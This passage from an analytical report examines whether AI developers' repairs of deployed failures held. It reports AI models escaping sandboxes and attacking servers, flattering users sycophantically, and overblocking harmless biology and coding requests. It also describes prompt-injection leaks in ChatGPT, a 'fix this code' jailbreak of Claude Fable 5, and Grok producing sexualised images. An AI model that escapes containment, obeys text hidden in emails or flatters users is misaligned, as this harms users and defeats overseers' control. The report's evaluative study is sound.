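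But these comparisons mostly concern broad categories of harm. A developer can report a better score for dangerous advice even though a repaired failure in that category has returned. The audit didn't check whether developers retest individual failures, and it covered only what they publish, so some may run such tests privately. One researcher did the scoring, and the co-author then checked the evidence.

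Even a published retest may be hard to connect to the product people use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't identify which dated version produced them. Anthropic came closest to making this connection, stating that it tested the final released version of Opus 4.7, though some of its figures are the highest from several internal versions. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

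Someone who reported the cleaning-product failure could therefore find it again under the same product name and not know whether the repair had failed, a new release had undone it, or that product had never received it. The developer would have to publish the exact version and settings it tested, with the number of trials and failures for that problem, to settle this.

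## Deployed systems in which a failure returned after an announced fix

Outsiders usually cannot tell why a failure returned, but in three prominent cases they learned enough to make a good guess. xAI restricted one way of using Grok, but other ways still worked. OpenAI closed one route by which ChatGPT could leak private emails, and the researchers who had reported it found another. OpenAI also withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but the model it restored was still sycophantic, though less so.

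### Grok's sexualised images of real people

People can use Grok through its own website and app, in a private chat on the social network X, or by tagging its account under a post there. Grok's replies to tags are public.

xAI had public warning of the failure months before it became notorious. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, reported on 6 May that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok then began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that".

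By late December the requests were working again, on a far larger scale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the surge began soon after the launch of a feature for altering images and videos. If that feature undid the earlier refusals, this was a regression, and rerunning the prompts from May before the launch would probably have caught it. But a timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, shows such requests increasing throughout December, so the refusals may have lapsed earlier.

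At the height of the failure, between 25 December and 1 January, AI Forensics collected 20,000 images from the public account without selecting for content. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of these people were women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, a few of them under five, though not always in minimal attire. Simple requests worked without a jailbreak. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that the total was at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

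X announced its fix in two stages. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users had previously made only 22% of the images, so the change shut out most of the people responsible, but it did not limit what subscribers could make. On 14 January, in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, X's safety team said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to subscribers too. X also promised to block such images on its other Grok features, but only in places where they are illegal. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development" the next day and kept its investigation open.

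The public account had improved by 13 and 14 January, when AI Forensics sampled it again and found that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire. X made its second announcement on 14 January, so the measures it announced then can't explain the whole fall. Earlier unannounced changes may have contributed, and so may the subscriber rule, which changed who was making requests. The percentage also doesn't show how many images the account was still posting.

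Other products hardly changed. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Images from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, were far more explicit than anything the public account had posted. On 20 January, Grok still produced sexualised images of individuals.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes in full a more direct test by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other clothed and asked Grok to put the person in a sexualised or humiliating pose. They invented stories in which the subject had not consented.

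| Dates (2026) | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter said the man in the photograph had suffered abuse as a child, and Grok still produced the images. Across both rounds, Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. In the other unsuccessful attempts, it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or showed a different person.

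The change may still have been reaching users during the first round, which began on the day of the announcement, but that can't explain the results of the second round two weeks later. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of progress, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. xAI didn't answer when the reporters asked what it had changed between the rounds.

They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. Three competitors were already preventing this failure, at least for plain requests, so xAI would struggle to argue, as developers sometimes can, that nobody knew how to prevent it.

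The fix also appeared to cover men less well than women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter for The Verge uploaded pictures of himself. Grok removed his clothing for free in its app, on its website and in the chat window on X. One reporter's photographs can't show how Grok treats men in general, but the result is consistent with a fix built around the examples in the news, most of which involved women.

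xAI's reply to Reuters was an automatic-sounding "Legacy Media Lies", sent repeatedly. In April, after NBC reported that people were still creating sexual deepfakes, X's safety account answered that it strictly prohibited them. That was a statement about what users may do, and it left open what the software would refuse to do.

Two months later, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported on hundreds of public Grok Imagine links. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some photorealistic. The subjects included several celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The posts had no time stamps, so some may date from before the January restrictions, although people had shared some of the links on X in the preceding days. Even so, xAI was still hosting the material five months after it had promised to act. After WIRED asked for comment,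 the images disappeared from Grok.com and X removed the posts that linked to them. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* calls this a "quiet clean-up". It dealt with the items WIRED had found, which is equivalent to blocking a single prompt.

X gave its fullest defence in November, when Oregon and Virginia joined the plaintiffs suing over the images. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, it said that offenders had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. This doesn't fit the public account in December or the Reuters tests, in which people simply asked, though some users of Grok Imagine may well have worked hard to get round its filters. xAI's safety team also had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited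 by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

### The British and European investigations of X

Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) says that the regulator contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), Ofcom's researchers were also to test X and its Grok features in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

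The case was still open at Ofcom's latest update on 14 October. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has made no finding that X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

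The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the October update as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. The article also mentions the Reuters reporters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images after users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom's case page gives no results from its own audit.

The investigation did lead X to repair a different fault. Ofcom found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still open pornography on X. It told the company, which changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom then set aside the part of the case that concerned children's access to harmful material. It made no finding on that part and may return to it, for example if the fault comes back. The News International adds that Ofcom will keep monitoring the age checks.

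The European Union opened its case on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before doing so. The investigation therefore includes X's conduct before the first complaint. The Commission had also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, which could help establish what the company knew and when.

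Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the case as undecided. Her study of X's three annual risk reports found that none mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A company is likely to overlook a product when making repairs if it did not include that product in its risk assessment.

The investigations may have a similar gap. AI Forensics argues that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers Grok on X but not Grok's separate website and apps, and warns that harmful functions can move to services the law doesn't cover. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants and concludes that it is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. The Commission's decision could settle how far that argument applies. Meanwhile, the EU has begun to apply a separate ban on AI tools that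 undress people in images.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The failure in the second case exposed private data, and nobody outside the companies involved would have noticed it. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature reads websites and, with permission, a user's emails before it writes a report. In June 2025 researchers at Radware, an Israeli security company, found that the feature was vulnerable to prompt injection. If an email in the inbox contained hidden instructions, ChatGPT might follow them while carrying out an ordinary request and send the user's personal information to an outsider.

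Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer's security software could not detect the leak.

Radware reported the flaw privately on 18 June. OpenAI repaired it by early August and marked the report resolved on 3 September, and Radware published its findings two weeks later. Up to this point, the case followed the usual pattern for a conventional security hole.

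The fix focused on how the data got out. ChatGPT had been adding private information to a web address and then opening it, which sent the information to whoever ran the site. After the fix, ChatGPT would open links only as it found them, even if told to add something.

That fix covered the reported method and close variants, but not the whole class of failure. An unaltered link can also leak data, because the person who runs a website can see which of its pages a visitor opens. Radware used this to extract data again without breaking the new rule. It reported the variant, which it named ZombieAgent, on 26 September, eight days after publishing the original. The researchers also showed that hidden instructions could plant a lasting rule in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, so that the leak could continue after ChatGPT had processed the first email.

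OpenAI introduced a second fix on 16 December, and Radware published the variant on 8 January 2026. ChatGPT may now open a link from an email only if the user supplied the link in the chat or it appears in an established public index of web pages. OpenAI compiles the index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it cannot contain a particular user's secrets. The second fix leaves an attacker far fewer options than the first, which restricted how ChatGPT could modify a link but not which links it could open.

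Neither fix changes the weakness that made both attacks possible. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email both as tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish which it should follow. Pascal Geenens, Radware's head of threat intelligence, told Ars Technica that such guardrails are quick fixes for specific attacks and do not solve prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

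OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix the first reported failure and 81 days to fix the second, but the failure class was open for much longer than either repair took. The variant would likely have worked all along, in which case someone who knew both methods could have extracted data at any time in the six months between 18 June and 16 December. A developer that published only its average repair time would report about nine weeks.

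From June, OpenAI had notice that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT leak private data, whatever route the data took. It would be unfair to say it should have foreseen this exact variant then. But a team that spent a few days looking for other routes after the first fix, as Radware apparently did, would have had a good chance of finding this one before September.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

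GPT-4o became sycophantic after an OpenAI update, not because of an attack. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and within two days users were posting screenshots of absurd praise, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated someone for giving up their medication.

According to OpenAI's own account, published a week after the release, some expert testers, who talk to each new model informally, had warned that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, as did a trial comparing the reactions of a small group of users who received the new version with everyone else's. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy, so there was no figure to support the testers' impression. OpenAI went ahead with the release and has since called this the wrong decision.

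The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting this failure, because people tend to like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. A company that judges a release by users' approval may therefore mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

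The same preference seems to have helped cause the failure. OpenAI believes that the new reward signal based on users' ratings weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI rolled back the update and added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These promises are as much a part of the remediation as the rollback, because they affect every later model.

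Within two weeks, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, independently retested ChatGPT with simple tests in which it had to choose between options after learning which one the user preferred. In some tests it still sided with the user. In others it now sided against the user, which is no better, since a useful adviser's answer shouldn't depend on what the user wants to hear. Adler's tests were artificial and covered only a few kinds of question, but they were an early sign that going back to the previous version had not solved the problem.

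When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, more than three months after the rollback, its own figures also showed that it could now build a model less than half as sycophantic as the repaired GPT-4o. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. In an early measurement on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

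OpenAI did not publish a score for the April update on the same test, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the rollback removed. The company had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards. This addresses the cause directly, but a model trained against one measure of a fault may do better on similar measures than it does in general.

Whether this counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly one defines the failure. If the failure was the extravagant flattery of late April, OpenAI fixed it in about three days. If it was a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the rollback only reduced it to its earlier level. The broader definition fits the evidence on causes better, since OpenAI attributes the April flattery to a weakened restraint on a tendency that was already there.

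OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but restored it within days as an option for paying subscribers, after many users protested that they had lost a companion or a writing partner. The decision is defensible, because warmth is different from sycophancy and adults may reasonably prefer one style of conversation to another. But OpenAI had just published figures showing that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5, and the people most attached to it may also have been the most affected by its sycophancy.

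OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, nine and a half months after the rollback. The company said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of people. It did not cite sycophancy, although several families had by then sued the company over harm they attributed to the model. The removal ended the failure in that version on ChatGPT, but business customers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

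### Why the three repairs fell short

| Case | What the first fix changed | What it left in place | A check that would probably have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Grok's public account on X | The private chat, the website, the app and Grok Imagine | Sending the same requests to every product |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's ability to add data to a link | Other ways for data to leave, and obedience to text in emails | Asking testers who know about the fix to get data out by any means |
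| GPT-4o | The April version of the model | Training that rewarded agreeable answers | Measuring sycophancy in the restored version |

These checks take very different amounts of work. Nine reporters with some photographs found the gap in Grok's fix within three days, and xAI could have done the same in an afternoon. Finding the ZombieAgent variant took skilled researchers, but only a few. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had to develop a way to measure sycophancy and then train another model. A recurrence is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness in Grok's case than in GPT-4o's.

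The explanation for Grok is also the least certain of the three. The fix may have covered only one surface because engineers rushed, starting with the product that was attracting the most attention and never finishing the rest. It could equally have been a choice. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, and Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and market value. X denies this, and the evidence available to outsiders is consistent with both explanations. The repair would be the same in either case, but the difference matters a great deal in judging the company's conduct.

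The developers' announcements also differed in how well they matched what had changed. X's January statement was literally accurate, since it referred to "the Grok account", but many readers would have understood it to mean that Grok no longer undressed people. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI named the version it had withdrawn, the tests it had lacked and the changes it planned, so outsiders could later check whether the company had kept its word. The public learned what the ShadowLeak fix covered mainly from Radware, and only after the researchers had found a way around it.

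### Limits of journalists' and vendors' tests

Outsiders discovered most of these recurrences, so their tests are indispensable, but the tests are better at showing that a failure still exists than at measuring how often it occurs. The Reuters reporters chose their prompts to find out whether Grok would cooperate. Their 82% success rate applies only to those prompts, and the rate across all user requests in January could have been much higher or lower. AI Forensics came closer to measuring real use because it collected whatever the public account posted, but it couldn't collect private chats, where most of the remaining problem probably was.

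The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have broken American law. Sexual images of children are the most serious harm and the hardest to test for, because a successful test would be a crime for anyone outside a few authorised bodies. Journalists can therefore report that a fix fails for adults in bikinis, but they can't establish whether it prevents sexual images of children.

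Radware sells protection against attacks like the ones it reported, so it gains from alarming results, and companies in its position seldom publish failed attempts. OpenAI confirmed the flaws by fixing them, but a demonstration by experts on accounts they control doesn't show how often the attack would work against ordinary users, or whether criminals ever used it.

A test that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. If Reuters had received 43 refusals in late January, they could have meant that xAI had fixed the whole class of failures, blocked the wording in the first article or restricted the reporters' accounts. To know which, someone would need to see what xAI had changed and its internal test results.

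A regulator can demand that information. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the British parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done with the images. Ofcom has legal powers to obtain X's records and can compare them with the results of its own audit. Doing so could establish when xAI changed each product and whether the change worked, but nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not yet published an answer.

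## Taking a model offline: Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's training pauses

xAI and OpenAI kept Grok and ChatGPT running while they worked on repairs. In the summer of 2026, two developers stopped instead. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks after an order from the US government, and OpenAI twice paused training after its models escaped from closed test environments. Stopping contains a failure completely while it lasts, but somebody then has to decide when it is safe to start again.

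### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers meant to block help with hacking. CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, internal and external red teams spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

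Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described the method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

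A patch can help an attacker as well as a defender, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported on 15 June that Amazon's findings reached the White House partly through a phone call from its chief executive, Andy Jassy. It was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had notice of the bypass, or whether it had a fair chance to repair it before the government acted.

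On 12 June the government applied export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

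### Whether the bypass justified a shutdown

The government's case rested on possible future harm. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials feared that a jailbreak would open up abilities Anthropic itself had called dangerous, and Amazon's report convinced them that such jailbreaks were imminent. The fear had some basis, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards block those abilities in Fable 5.

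In response, Anthropic reran the tasks in Amazon's report on weaker models and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit. In an open letter that Kahn quotes, about 100 security professionals similarly argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". If that is right, the suspension did little to limit attackers, who could use another model, but took away a tool that defenders relied on.

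But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, some of which were already public. It doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced if asked to "fix this code" when the code had a flaw that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes don't establish this. It could have tested the claim by trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 had found.

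Other critics doubted that safety was the real reason. Senator Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic may have helped prompt the controls by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The case is therefore weak evidence of how severe a failure must be before a government will take a model offline.

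### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more specific than Anthropic's announcement. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who tried a hundred times would probably succeed at least once. Anthropic adds that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

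CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support for Fable 5's protection as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the repair, because the praise also covers the version that Amazon got past. Anthropic's summary gives no before-and-after success rates from CAISI's tests.

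The switch to Opus 4.8 also makes the new classifier's benefit hard to judge. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find every flaw that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop it, someone who repeats Amazon's requests may get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier is worthwhile mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, a possibility Anthropic played down.

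Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* raises the broader objection that Fable 5 can still find the flaws, and that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The objection fairly describes the limits of the 99% figure. But the new classifier is one of several safeguards, and a narrow repair can be adequate for a narrow failure. It would not be enough to address the danger the government described, that other, more serious jailbreaks would follow.

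Anthropic partly addressed that danger. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit new jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share each new safeguard for independent testing, and give officials early access to its most capable future models. These measures could speed up the next repair, but they don't expand what the current repair covers.

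The repair inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Moussouris had warned in June that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence, since defenders' work involves finding flaws, patching them and testing the patches. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. When Anthropic announced the repair on 30 June, it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris took this as confirmation in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that organisations without access to Mythos 5 would be left more exposed.

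She was right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown because Anthropic gave no figure for the added false refusals. Most users would hardly notice if the classifier interrupted one debugging session in a thousand, but one in ten would be a serious loss. Anthropic measured how often the repair blocks the reported technique and should have published the matching figure for harmless requests.

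Anthropic did publish such a figure when it later repaired the biology safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 had blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic's tests suggested the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. As a result, it sent even people asking about their symptoms or lab results to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The 7 August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

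Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no rate. It does report the harm to legitimate users, which it left out when it published the share of attacks blocked in the cyber repair.

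The biology case also shows the advantage of starting with a safeguard that is too broad. Anthropic estimates that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It chose to block too much at launch and narrow the filter two months later, which protected against a catastrophic failure but caused many minor ones.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published the draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

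An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level.

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
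3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak goes to CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same behavior today would be rated CJS-0, because any ordinary scanner can also find the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

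Amazon's technique would probably get the same result. If weaker models could do everything in the report, as Anthropic found, the capability gain is zero and the bypass that took Fable 5 offline was a CJS-0. An official who believed the technique would also work on harder flaws would give it at least one point for capability gain. The other axes would then count, including a full score for discoverability, since the three words had been in the news since mid-June. The scale shows that Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about capability gain, though it doesn't resolve that disagreement.

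Once the assessor has calculated a level, reviewers may raise it but not lower it, because Anthropic thinks the formula may miss part of the danger. For example, a narrow jailbreak might reveal one devastating flaw or combine with another open jailbreak. Reviewers may also raise the level when no quick repair exists, which would apply to Amazon's technique if Moussouris was right that nobody can meaningfully fix it. The rule also prevents developers who grade their own products from arguing for a lower level afterwards. They can still choose low scores on the four axes, so the rule works best if somebody else does the scoring.

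When severity is measured against other tools, a jailbreak that a developer leaves unrepaired for a year could be given a lower level because competitors' models have caught up. The lower level makes sense as a measure of added danger, but using it to judge how well the developer responded would reward waiting.

The scale would be more useful for judging repairs if each level had a deadline. On 28 November 2026, Anthropic's published version was still labelled an early draft and set no deadlines. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's promise in its June announcement to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed that a case belongs to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. The promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take and no deadline for finishing the repair.

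### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's failures occurred before release, in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run untested models. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents got out of one, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents had first exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. They then used another company's exposed sandbox as a base. According to OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

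OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It described the repairs on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It put stronger walls around any work that runs code written by a model, and cut higher-risk work off from the internet. It designed these controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to let a model out.
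- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Before July, some of these had gone unmonitored. The added monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches.
- It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were to stop the work.

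OpenAI reviewed each piece of work separately and restarted those that met the new requirements, while its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs stayed on hold. This kept the riskiest work stopped, but it relied on OpenAI correctly judging which environments were secure.

### The second pause, and whether the failure was the same

On 20 September, another model working on an information-search task escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The model used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

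The July escape used a then-unknown flaw in Artifactory, another company's software, while the September escape used a gap in OpenAI's own network restrictions. If the known failure was the Artifactory flaw, it did not recur. But in August OpenAI had set out to stop models from reaching the internet without permission, and by that definition the September escape was a variant of the same failure. OpenAI had promised that no single compromise would let a model out, but in September one gap was enough. Kahn also concludes that the August measures were insufficient.

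The consequences were much smaller this time, since the model asked a chatbot for help and did not attack anyone. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August procedure, staff should have stopped it within half an hour unless they had shown the alert to be false. OpenAI had repaired detection without making sure that an alert would stop the run. A drill with a harmless staged escape would probably have revealed this.

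OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume only when it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run with better alignment. This treats the model's behaviour as part of the failure, because closing the gap in the network alone would have left a model that looks for ways out.

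During the pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models improve.

The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the main repair, an "offline world" for training in which models no longer have live internet access. Campbell (2026) also reported this change in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. They found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers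 that isolate a program from the real one), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

This test was much broader than the one OpenAI had described earlier in the year. In July OpenAI had checked a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. A replay like this is a good regression test, but it can only cover failures that have already happened, so it would not have included the DNS route. Models that are free to search for any exit can find routes that no one has used, but only routes within their ability, so a more capable model may find others.

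OpenAI also dealt with the failed shutdown. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order. In September, a person took up to 18 minutes just to acknowledge the alert.

### What was enough to resume

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters had improved. Taking Fable 5 offline had cut users off from a model they had already built into their work. Holding a model back before release avoids that disruption, and the public can't exploit a jailbreak in an unreleased model.

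| Stop | What was enough to resume | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | A classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, with promises of closer cooperation | The US government, after CAISI's tests |
| OpenAI, July to August | Stronger isolation and monitoring for each piece of work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | A closed gap and further red-teaming | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's release hold, November | Better misuse filters | Anthropic |

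The condition for ending Anthropic's hold is the vaguest of the four. Almost any change to the filters could count as an improvement, so outsiders need a target to tell whether the company has met the condition, such as a minimum number of hours that skilled attackers must need to bypass them.

The government accepted a repair aimed at one reported technique, even though it had justified the shutdown by the prospect of others. OpenAI's first set of repairs was broader, but the company restarted work before anyone had found the remaining way out. Its second set comes closest to covering a whole failure class, because OpenAI removed internet access and then had capable attackers look for what remained. However, OpenAI chose the test, ran it and judged the result, although it had said in August that it intended to involve outside organisations. Of the three repairs, only the first and narrowest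 received an outside check. OpenAI could have added one to the broadest by inviting CAISI to attack the offline environment before training resumed.

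## What incident databases and vulnerability records show

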